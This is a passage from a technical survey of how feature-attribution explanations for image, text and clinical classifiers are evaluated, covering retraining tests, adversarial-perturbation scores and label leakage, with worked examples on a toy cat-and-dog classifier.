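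The proof, in the extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), relies on an approximation, and the increase doesn't always occur. If only one cat in the collection wore a collar, a collar in the original pictures would almost rule out "cat", providing 0.23 bits of information. Removing the dogs' collars would reduce this to 0.01 bits. Information can survive removal in the way the theorem describes, but how much survives depends on the data.

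The second theorem explains why even a feature that supports a class can get a negative score. Let ξ_k be the amount a feature adds to the logit of class k. Cai and colleagues call the feature a weak positive contributor to class y if

1 < e^(ξ_y) < Σ w_k × e^(ξ_k), summed over the rivals k,

where w_k is the probability of rival k divided by the total probability of all the rivals, both computed without the feature. The first inequality means that the feature raises the logit of y. The second means that it raises the rivals' logits more, on this weighted average. The theorem states that such a feature lowers the probability of y.

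Suppose the collar also added 0.5 to the cat logit in the toy classifier, while still adding 1 to the dog logit. For an animal with fur and whiskers:

| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Fish logit | Cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the collar | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| With the collar | 6.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Here e^0.5 is 1.65. Without the collar, dog has 97% of the probability assigned to cat's rivals and fish has 3%, so the weighted average is 0.97 × e¹ + 0.03 × e⁰ = 2.67. Since 1.65 lies between 1 and 2.67, the collar is a weak positive contributor to "cat". It raises the cat logit by 0.5 but lowers the cat probability by 0.06.

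An accurate attribution for a probability can therefore give negative scores to parts of the object, such as the collar, and ROAR will leave those parts in the picture. An attribution for the logit would give the collar a positive score.

### Ranking by size, keeping features and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to ignore the sign of the scores and remove the features with the largest magnitudes. Hooker and colleagues in effect did this when they squared the scores before ranking them. Squaring moved derivatives, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop from worse than random removal to slightly better. This supports the argument about negative scores, but it does not explain most of the gap between these methods and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

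Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-scored features, remove the rest, and retrain the model. In this test, called keep and retrain, the new model should have high accuracy if the attribution is good. The attribution no longer has to include every informative feature, only features that are informative enough. In the example with whiskers and collars, a model retrained on just the whiskers could reach perfect accuracy, so the correct attribution would pass.

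They also replace retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training the original model on the altered images. The fastest version adjusts only the final layer. It uses 10% of the training images for 10% as many rounds of training, which makes it 100 times faster than keep and retrain.

The table gives the accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed, first for random removal and then for Integrated Gradients. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL10 contains photographs.

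| Test | Better result | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lower | 78.6%, 97.0% | 63.3%, 79.5% | 60.2%, 60.7% |
| Keep and retrain | Higher | 78.6%, 99.0% | 63.3%, 83.9% | 60.2%, 72.0% |
| Keep and fine-tune the whole model | Higher | 56.0%, 99.0% | 42.2%, 70.0% | 33.9%, 42.6% |
| Keep and fine-tune the final layer | Higher | 32.9%, 96.5% | 19.1%, 31.6% | 15.3%, 36.3% |
| Remove by size and fine-tune the final layer | Lower | 32.9%, 11.4% | 19.1%, 19.7% | 15.3%, 13.2% |

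Integrated Gradients does worse than random under ROAR but much better than random in every test that keeps the top features. It beats plain derivatives and SmoothGrad in all of those tests, though on CIFAR-10 with full retraining it leads SmoothGrad by only 0.4 points. Removing features by size gives less consistent results, since on CIFAR-10 it does no better than random removal.

Hooker and colleagues had also tried keep and retrain, but found that it barely distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR looked better at telling methods apart because the earlier comparison mixed methods that produce negative scores with methods that don't.

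The new results call for caution because Cai and colleagues judge the tests partly by whether Integrated Gradients ranks first, as they expected from theory. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a reference, and they fill in removed pixels from that same reference, so the test may favour it.

Masks that reveal the class are also a bigger problem when a test keeps the top features. This leakage keeps accuracy high, which makes an attribution look worse under ROAR but better in a test where high accuracy is good. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.5% when only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest were kept, 84.2% with only the 10% it scored lowest, and 63.3% with random pixels. The lowest-scored pixels may have done so well because features with negative scores are informative, but the shapes of both masks could also have revealed the class. Training a network on the masks alone,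 as Rong and colleagues did, would help to separate the two explanations.

Cai and colleagues didn't expect one result in these tests. On SwinT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did little better than random removal. One possible reason is that effects cancel along the method's path from the reference to the image. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the output stays at 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features score 0 even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise along the path restored the method's performance.

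### What a new model can reveal about the old one

Even with all these corrections, full retraining measures the accuracy of a different model. Hooker and colleagues argue that if removing some features lowers the new model's accuracy, those features were very likely informative to the original too, since both models have the same design and learned the same task. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the original didn't need the features or the data contain substitutes for them. On this argument, a good ROAR score is evidence for an attribution, but a bad one is inconclusive.

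The opposing answer is that retraining tests whether an attribution finds useful features in the dataset rather than the features the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR alongside an ordinary removal test, makes this distinction, and Madsen and colleagues accept that their version evaluates a type of model rather than a particular one. The random rectangles also weaken the case for trusting good scores. Removing them greatly lowered accuracy, and the missing pixels may well have affected the original model's predictions, but choosing them required no knowledge of that model.

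Suppose two models classify the collection of cats with whiskers and dogs with collars, one using only whiskers and the other only collars. Both label every picture correctly. An attribution that marks both features as important is wrong about each model, but it gets the best ROAR score for both, because removing both features leaves a retrained model no way to tell cats from dogs. The correct attributions mark one feature each, and both get the worst score, because a retrained model can use the other feature.

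Fine-tuning only the final layer is a compromise between retraining the whole model and not retraining it. The frozen layers still extract the same patterns from the pixels, so the result depends on what the original model learned to detect. But the new final layer can weight those patterns differently. If the original model detected collars but didn't use them to choose a label, the fine-tuned model could start using them.

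For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* fine-tunes the original model on inputs with masked words, so that removal tests can be run on that model instead of a retrained one. In each fine-tuning batch, half the examples have a random share of their words masked, anywhere from none to all, and the other half are left intact. This doesn't help explain a model that is already in use and was never trained this way.

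## Whether small changes that flip the label reveal its supporting features

Unlike retraining, which replaces the model being explained, some methods keep the model and change the input only slightly. They search for the smallest change that flips the label, on the assumption that it alters the features that supported the original label. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) presents an attribution method of this kind and treats it as obvious that the features causing the shift "play a crucial role in the model's decision".

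Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations. They are usually too small for people to notice, and algorithms typically find them by following the model's derivatives.

### Two assumptions and two scores

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, turned to small perturbations to avoid choosing a replacement value. They make two assumptions:

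1. If the important features stay fixed, changes to the other features have a weaker influence on the prediction.
2. If only the important features can change, even small changes can easily flip the label.

For any set of features S, they define

robustness(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ is zero outside S.

Here f gives the label, δ is the change to the input x, and ‖δ‖ is its size. In their experiments the size is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An explanation that marks a set S_r as relevant gets two scores:

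- Robustness-S̄_r allows changes only to the features outside the marked set. Higher is better.
- Robustness-S_r allows changes only to the marked features. Lower is better.

A ranking is scored by marking more and more of its top features and computing the area under the resulting curve. Finding the exact smallest change that flips the label is impractical for modern networks, so the evaluation uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps along the derivatives. PGD can miss a smaller change, so it may overestimate both scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same assumptions but replaces the attack with a verified limit on how far another class's score could exceed the predicted class's score. In one example, another class can overtake "dog" if the dog's head can change, but not if the head stays fixed.

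These are Hsieh and colleagues' averages for 100 ImageNet pictures:

| How the features were ranked | Only other features change (higher is better) | Only top features change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Derivatives | 27.13 | 45.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| Occlusion | 22.29 | 58.46 |
| SHAP | 18.25 | 60.02 |
| At random | 17.98 | 56.11 |

Greedy-AS is Hsieh and colleagues' own method and optimises these scores directly, so its lead is expected. Plain derivatives also score well, which is more surprising because Iselborn and colleagues found that they barely beat random scores on deletion tests. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that derivatives do well here because they don't need a replacement value. Another likely reason is that small perturbations follow the derivatives, so the test favours attributions that also measure derivatives.

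### The smallest change in the toy classifier

Suppose the toy classifier's features can take any value, so that lowering whiskers to 0.6 makes them fainter and raising the collar to 1.2 makes it more conspicuous. For the full input, the margin of cat over dog is 2 × whiskers − collar = 1. The smallest change that brings it to zero is

change in feature i = −m × g_i / Σ g_k²,

where m is the margin, g_i is its derivative with respect to feature i, and the sum runs over all the features. The derivatives for fur, whiskers and collar are 0, 2 and −1, and their squares add up to 5. The smallest change therefore leaves the fur alone, lowers whiskers by 0.4 and raises the collar by 0.2, a distance of 0.447. Both logits are then 5.2, and any further step in the same direction changes the label to "dog".

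Lowering the whiskers weakens the support for "cat", while raising the collar strengthens the support for "dog". Ranking features by how far they moved would put the collar second, although it counted against "cat" from the start, and fur last, although it contributed 4 of the 6 points for "cat". Fur's low rank is defensible on the comparison view, but the collar doesn't support "cat" on either view.

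If an animal has fur and whiskers but no collar, the margin is 2, and the smallest change lowers whiskers by 0.8 and raises the collar by 0.4. One can reasonably say that the missing collar helped "cat" win. In both cases the collar moves half as far as the whiskers, because the formula uses each feature's derivative and uses its value only to compute the margin. The size of the change therefore doesn't show whether a feature's absence helped the label or its presence hurt it.

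Hsieh and colleagues regard sensitivity to absent features as an advantage, and for handwritten digits it often is. When they asked why a 7 was not a 9, their method highlighted the empty area in the upper left, where an extra stroke would make the 7 look like a 9. When they asked why it was not a 2, the method highlighted the lower right.

### Holding the explanation fixed

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues had already proposed a score equivalent to Robustness-S̄_r in *c-Eval* (2019). The c-Eval of an explanation is the size of the smallest change that flips the label while every feature in the explanation stays fixed. Adding features to an explanation can only raise its c-Eval, so Vu and colleagues compare only explanations of similar size.

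For a linear classifier, this score has a simple geometry. The boundary between cat and dog is a flat surface, and the shortest way to reach it is at a right angle. Fixing a feature rules out movement in one direction, so the route gets longer if it needed that direction. With a set e fixed and one rival class, the distance is

c(e) = m / √(Σ g_k²), summed over the features k outside e.

For the toy input, the two kinds of score are:

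| Feature in the explanation | Only other features change (c-Eval) | Only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.447 | 1.375 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 0.5 |
| Collar | 0.5 | 1 |

Both scores correctly rank whiskers first, and both rank the collar above fur. Holding the fur constant doesn't lengthen the route, and changing only the fur never makes dog score higher than cat. The 1.375 is the distance to a tie with fish, which requires a negative amount of fur.

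The geometry also predicts a relation between an explanation and everything left out of it:

1 / c(nothing fixed)² = 1 / c(e)² + 1 / c(all features except e)².

For whiskers this gives 5 = 1 + 4. Vu and colleagues checked the relation on three image networks with one photograph and found that it nearly held. The boundaries near that photograph may therefore be almost flat, which would make the linear analysis a fair guide to what c-Eval measures there.

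Limits on the features' values can change the result. If no feature in the toy example can exceed 1, the collar in the full input can't rise, and nothing can flip the label while whiskers stay fixed. The c-Eval of whiskers is then infinite, which is equivalent to whiskers being a sufficient set. A finite c-Eval guarantees only that no smaller change to the other features flips the label. An attack can't guarantee even this, because it may miss the smallest change that flips the label.

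The scores also depend on how one measures size. Vu and colleagues use straight-line distance but note that nobody has established which measure suits explanations. The choice affects even the toy example:

| Measure of size | Change in whiskers | Change in collar |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | −0.50 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| Largest single change | −0.33 | +0.33 |

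With the first measure, the collar plays no part. With the last, it changes as much as the whiskers.

Differences in c-Eval scores between explanations can be small. For a photograph that a network labelled "Bernese mountain dog", a LIME explanation scored 0.6297, while a plain square in the centre of the picture scored 0.6154. Vu and colleagues take this as evidence that LIME did better, but the gap is only about 2%.

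Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, adapted the two assumptions to text and tables. Their method changes only the features in the explanation, and its score is

validity / proximity,

where validity is the share of inputs whose label flips and proximity is the average distance between the original and altered inputs. They point out that two sentences ending in "good" and "bad" become identical once someone deletes the last word, while a replacement can keep them apart. But changing "film" to "failure" might make a favourable review negative, even if "film" did nothing to make it favourable.

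### Ranking image segments by the strength of an attack

Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, turn the perturbation itself into an explanation. Their method, AXAI, reasons that an attack will alter the important parts of an input most strongly:

1. Attack the image with PGD and record how much each pixel value changes.
2. Keep only the values that changed most, in either direction.
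3. Divide the image into segments.
4. Rank the segments by the share of their values that remain after step 2, and show the top few.

On an ordinary processor, this took 6.6 seconds, compared with 35 for SHAP and 105 for LIME.

To choose a threshold for step 2, they took images whose label the full attack had already flipped. They attacked only the values that had fallen or risen most, adding more until the label flipped. On average, this took the 15% that had fallen most and the 15% that had risen most.

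They then measured a network's accuracy after attacks on different parts of the distribution. Low accuracy means that the attack worked. The results for ResNet34 on ImageNet were:

| Share of values in the two ends | Accuracy when only the ends are attacked | Accuracy when only the middle is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.12 |

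Attacking the 30% of values at the ends did far more damage than attacking the middle 70%. The results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. As the attacked middle portion grew from 70% to 98% of the values, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.26, rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.07, although a wider attack should do more damage.

The ImageNet result is good evidence that the attack's effect is concentrated in the values it alters most, but this would be true of almost any efficient attack. In the toy example, the whiskers account for 0.8 of the fall in the margin and the collar for 0.2, in proportion to the squares of their changes. If the changes to an image followed a bell curve and the model were linear, the 30% of values changed most would produce about 78% of the effect. The test would give this result whether the altered values had supported the label, opposed it or been absent. AXAI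 also treats increases and decreases alike, so it would count the collar as support for the label "cat".

### Patterns that people can't see

Perturbations often look like faint noise, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they can act on features of the class. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if the average of y × g(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each input. A useful feature that isn't robust predicts the class in ordinary images, but a tiny perturbation can make it indicate the other class.

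To test whether such features exist, they perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. Almost every image now looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unperturbed images with their true labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and the new network was 62.0% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

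Some of this success may come from visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust features in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment. Because this is a lower bound, it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from patterns people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, for the model, these patterns are as much features of a class as a tail or ears.

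The experiment supports the idea that perturbations contain real features, but it also shows that those features belong to the class the attack targeted, like the raised collar in the toy example. If someone perturbs a picture of a dog towards "cat", a new network can learn about cats from it only if the perturbation adds evidence for cat.

Newer results suggest that models use these patterns widely. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 81.62% accuracy on two-class chest X-rays and 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. On the tissue images, a network trained to resist perturbations scored 76.08% and an ordinary one scored 88.55%. On corrupted versions of those images, the resistant network did better,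 scoring 45.78% against 24.89%. An explanation based only on visible anatomy would leave out part of what the ordinary network uses.

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such patterns can also support a wrong label in an unaltered photograph. For 4.3% of ImageNet's validation images, an ordinary ResNet-50 was wrong and a perturbation-resistant one was right. Removing fine detail from these images corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of them. Part of this recovery may be chance, since the network had been wrong on all of them and no alteration could have lowered its accuracy. Transplanting the fine detail into other photographs transferred the wrong label only 0.17% of the time. If these patterns are features, they depend heavily on the rest of the image.

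### Perturbations that exploit one network's quirks

Other perturbations don't seem to involve features of the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten similar ones. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network predict the intended wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. Networks trained on images perturbed this way and relabelled to match didn't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all perturbations exploit useful features.

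Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points, and recorded how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' average output. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the usual difference between natural images of the two classes. A score near 0 suggests that the perturbation exploited a quirk of the original network. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

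| Largest change allowed to any pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Successful perturbations scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The weakest attacks relied on quirks most often, which is a serious problem for methods that look for the smallest change. The evidence is indirect, because Crawford and colleagues set a fixed limit for each attack and didn't search for the smallest change to each image. The share of attacks that relied on quirks also depends on training. At the lowest limit, it fell from 51.4% to 9.2% with a procedure that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights.

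*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a mechanism that would weaken the assumption further. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap slightly, which is called superposition. An attacker can then change a target feature by nudging many unrelated ones. If each nudge adds 0.01 to the target, a hundred of them add 1. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of training against attacks, and had to measure superposition indirectly. If they are right, many of the features that a perturbation alters may have nothing to do with either class.

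Trying a perturbation on copies of the network can help identify quirks, but it doesn't determine whether an explanation should include them. A pattern that affects only one network is weak evidence about cats or dogs in general, but it may still have contributed to that network's label.

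## Whether explaining the predicted class exaggerates its support

An explanation that contains only features the model used can still mislead if it omits the features that counted against the label. The toy classifier gives the full input a cat probability of 0.73. Explaining "cat" with only its two supporting features, fur and whiskers, omits the collar and raises that probability to 0.88. Explaining "dog" with only fur and the collar omits the whiskers and raises the dog probability from 0.27 to 0.73, so the same input can appear to favor either class.

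*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose discharge summary implies a 55% chance of readmission and includes the phrase "pt denies chest pain". An explanation for "readmitted" omits "denies" because that word lowers the risk. Without it, the patient seems to have chest pain, and the apparent chance of readmission rises to 80%. The percentages are illustrative, but nearly all popular attribution methods allow this kind of omission.

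### Methods that take a class and methods that don't

Jethani and colleagues define three kinds of attribution method:

- A class-dependent method takes a class as well as an input, and its scores can change with the class. SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients all work this way.
- A predicted-label-dependent method is a class-dependent method that always explains the class the model predicted.
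- A distribution-aware method takes only the input. It measures how much the probabilities of all the classes change when features change, and favours features that keep those probabilities close to the original prediction.

They prove three lemmas about these methods. In the lemmas, F(y | features) is the true probability of label y given the values of those features.

The first lemma concerns explanations of the true label. For some class-dependent method and some data,

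average of log F(y | top features) > average of log F(y | all features).

When an explanation leaks the label, part of the input seems to predict the label better than the whole input does. In one example, x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 1/2, and the probability of class 1 is (x₁ + x₂)/2. If x₁ is 0.2, class 1 has a probability of 0.35 and class 0 has 0.65. The explanation method shows x₁ if it favours the true label, and otherwise shows x₂, which is uninformative. If the true label is 0, the reader sees x₁ and gives that label 0.65. If it is 1, the reader sees only x₂ and gives that label 0.5 instead of 0.35. The reader never gives the true label a probability below 0.5, because the method uses that label to choose what to show. This proves that leakage is possible, but not that SHAP or LIME leaks on any particular dataset.

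According to the second lemma, no method that uses only the input can have this advantage on average. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because selecting features processes the input. The lemma also covers methods that use the predicted label, because the model computes that label from the input. But the lemma is about averages and the true label, so an explanation can still overstate the support for the predicted class on a particular input.

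The third lemma states that, for some inputs and some method that depends on the predicted label, the predicted class is more probable given the top features than given all of them. The proof uses two features and three classes. Class 1 has a probability of 1 if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 0.5 otherwise, with the rest split equally between the other two classes. The model therefore always predicts class 1. The method shows x₁ if x₁ = 1, and x₂ otherwise. The last column of the table shows the result of instead picking the single feature that best preserves the probabilities of all three classes.

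| x₁, x₂ | Share of inputs | Probability of class 1 from both features | From the feature the method shows | From the feature that best preserves all the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.75 (x₁) | 0.50 (x₂) |
| 1, 0 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.75 (x₁) | 0.90 (x₂) |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 (x₂) | 0.50 (either) |
| 0, 0 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 (x₂) | 0.50 (x₁) |

The method overstates class 1 in the first and last rows, for different reasons. In the first row, 0.75 is the correct average for inputs with x₁ = 1, and an equally common understatement in the second row balances the overstatement. In the last row, the reader sees x₂ = 0 and infers 0.90, because x₁ is usually 1. But the method shows x₂ only when x₁ is 0, so a reader who knew this would infer 0.50.

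The lemma doesn't show how often real methods overstate the support for the predicted class, or by how much. It also doesn't show that distribution-aware methods never do so.

### Preserving the whole distribution

The remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, SHAP-KL, keeps the Shapley value but changes what it divides up. Ordinary SHAP values a set of features S by the probability of one class. SHAP-KL values it by

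v(S) = −Σ P(k | all features) × log [P(k | all features) / P(k | S)], summed over all classes k.

Without the minus sign, the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A feature gets a high score if adding it brings the prediction closer to the one from the full input, regardless of which class it supports. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) shows that these scores add up to the divergence between the full prediction and the prediction with no features known. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce the scores in a single pass.

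These are the scores for the toy classifier, with features removed by setting them to 0:

| | Fur | Whiskers | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the cat probability | 0.14 | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| SHAP-KL | 0.32 | 0.42 | −0.05 |

SHAP-KL gives fur much more credit because fur rules out fish, which matters for the whole distribution even though it doesn't separate cat from dog. But the collar still comes last, so showing the top two features gives a cat probability of 0.88. Leaving out either of the other features would distort the distribution even more. SHAP-KL therefore can't guarantee that a short list of features will include the evidence for a rival class.

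SHAP-KL's top feature isn't always the best one to show alone, either. Fur alone gives cat and dog 0.49 each, which is closer to the full prediction than the prediction from whiskers alone (a divergence of 0.12 against 0.25). Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that the best single feature may not belong to the best pair, so no single ranking is best for every number of features.

### Inclusion curves on clinical data

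To compare methods, they used an inclusion curve, which resembles the insertion test:

1. Train an evaluation model on inputs with random features masked, so that it can make predictions from any subset.
2. For each test input, keep the top n% of features according to the attribution, and record the logarithm of the probability that the evaluation model gives the true label.
3. Average this over all the test inputs, and repeat for values of n from 0 to 100.

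The area under the curve is called iAUC, and values closer to zero are better. The evaluation model never trains on masks from an attribution method, so it can't learn to predict the class from the masks' shape, as retrained models can.

Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on three tasks: detecting a heart conduction fault from electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many did better with some of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL rarely did, and then only slightly. By the second lemma, their small excess must come from errors in the evaluation model. The other methods' excess was larger, which suggests that most of it was leakage.

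The results were less clear when the methods explained the predicted label, which is how people would normally use them. The fairest comparison is between methods that differ mainly in whether they score one class or the whole distribution. SHAP-S is a version of SHAP that uses a model trained on masked inputs.

| iAUC | SHAP-S | SHAP-KL | FastSHAP | FastSHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.088 | −0.075 |
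| Retinal photographs | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.851 | −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.627 | −0.634 |

Scoring the whole distribution helped on the electrocardiograms and photographs, though the confidence intervals for SHAP-S and SHAP-KL overlap on the photographs. It did slightly worse on the discharge summaries. Jethani and colleagues tested only eight of the ten methods on the summaries, and the best were LIME and SHAP-S, which each explain one class. The researchers conclude that it isn't clear which kind of method to prefer for predicted labels.

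The comparison also favors SHAP-KL by design, because SHAP-KL was derived from a proof that the method with the highest possible iAUC is distribution-aware, given a perfect evaluation model and no access to true labels. iAUC also measures the probability of the true label, so it is only indirect evidence about how much an explanation overstates support for the predicted label.

### Selectors that encode the label

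In explanation methods such as L2X and INVASE, a selector network picks features for each input and a predictor network predicts the label from them. The two networks are trained together, with a limit or a penalty on the number of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the selector can classify the input and encode the label in its choice of features. With handwritten digits, it could pick one particular pixel for every 0 and a different one for every 1. The predictor could then get the label from the pixel's position alone, even if the pixel is plain black background.

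They checked for this by giving the selected pixels to an evaluation model trained on random selections, which had no chance to learn the code:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluation model |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Their remedy, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on random selections, so the predictor can't adapt to the selector's choices. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

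Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan may best predict whether a patient with chest pain will die. When troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can give the predictor only the heart scan or the X-ray and leave out troponin, because the choice of image already encodes the troponin result.

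Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that joint training on text can link a selected passage to a label even if the two are unrelated in the original data.

### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turn these observations into definitions. A selector has no label leakage if

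P(label | selected values) = P(label | selected values, and the fact that the selector chose them).

It has no feature leakage if the same holds for the values of the features it left out. Unlike in the first lemma, the selector can leak the label without seeing the true one.

Their example has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum:

| x₁, x₂ | Label | Selector shows | Labels possible from the value alone | Label once the selector's rule is known |
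|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | x₂ = 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | nothing | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |

A predictor that sees at most one of two numbers can still always give their sum correctly if it is given the selector's rule for choosing what to show. The selection itself reveals the label (label leakage) and the hidden values (feature leakage). For example, the selector shows x₁ = 1 only when x₂ is also 1, so the predictor can infer x₂ without seeing it.

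Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage exactly when the probability of selecting a set of features depends only on the values of those features. Even distribution-aware methods can fail this condition. In the earlier example with three classes, picking the feature that best preserves the distribution shows x₂ = 0 only when x₁ = 1. A reader who knew this would give class 1 a probability of 1 instead of 0.90.

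The paper's method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features in steps and basing each choice only on what it has already revealed. It therefore has to make the first choice before seeing any of the input. If all combinations of values are possible and the selector may show only one feature, its choice can't depend on the input. An attribution method that examines the whole input before ranking the features has no such restriction, so its choice of top features can reveal something about the rest.

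One test used ten binary features and compared each method's accuracy with the best possible without leakage for the same number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, while SUWR stayed within it. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, independently arrived at nearly the same definition of label leakage, which they call encoding. They also found encoding in explanations by the language model Llama 3. They gave the model reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked for the sentiment about the film and all the words the model had relied on. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the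 adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, even though the ending determined which adjective applied.

### The dispute over REAL-X

In *Hide&Seek* (2026), Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps extended the theory to what they call switch features, which matter only through the range they fall in. For example, temperature is a switch feature if a café's profit depends on hot chocolate sales below 20°C and on iced coffee sales above it. A selector can omit the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm. *Hide&Seek* proves that the usual training objective rewards this, because omitting the temperature saves a feature without losing accuracy.

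In their tests, the switch feature always mattered. It fell in each of two ranges half the time, so this strategy would omit it from half the explanations. INVASE included it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while REAL-X and their own method, Hide&Seek, typically included it every time. They conclude that REAL-X avoids leakage.

The 2024 results contradict this. Besides the test with ten features, Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X on images with four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X had to select a single patch, and it always selected the relevant animal picture, never the colour. The switch test probably missed this because it let REAL-X select as many features as it needed, while the image test allowed only one patch when two were necessary. A selector can therefore pass the switch test and still leak when it is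 limited to fewer features.

Hide&Seek replaces unselected features with random draws from the data, which makes it hard for the predictor to detect which features are missing. But people who read the explanation still see which features the selector chose. If that choice depended on the unselected features, it can reveal something about them.

### When a one-sided explanation is appropriate

One reply is that an explanation of the label "cat" is supposed to give the evidence for cat. Jethani and colleagues accept this for questions about a single class. For example, if a model predicts whether a molecule will stop a bacterium from growing, a chemist may want to know which parts of the molecule raise the predicted probability that it will, in order to design a better one. Evidence for the other outcome would distract from that goal.

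Although SHAP is class-dependent, the full list of SHAP scores doesn't exaggerate the support for the predicted class, because it includes the collar's score of −0.13 and the scores add up to the actual change in the cat probability. Showing only the top few features exaggerates the support, and so does using a method such as Grad-CAM, which sets negative values in its heatmap to zero.

A one-sided explanation misleads people who use it to judge how likely the class is. Jethani and colleagues imagine a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted passages in a patient's notes. The model's predicted risk of death is 52%, so there is almost as much evidence for survival as for death, but an explanation of "death" may highlight none of the evidence for survival. The clinician could miss facts that would change the patient's care.

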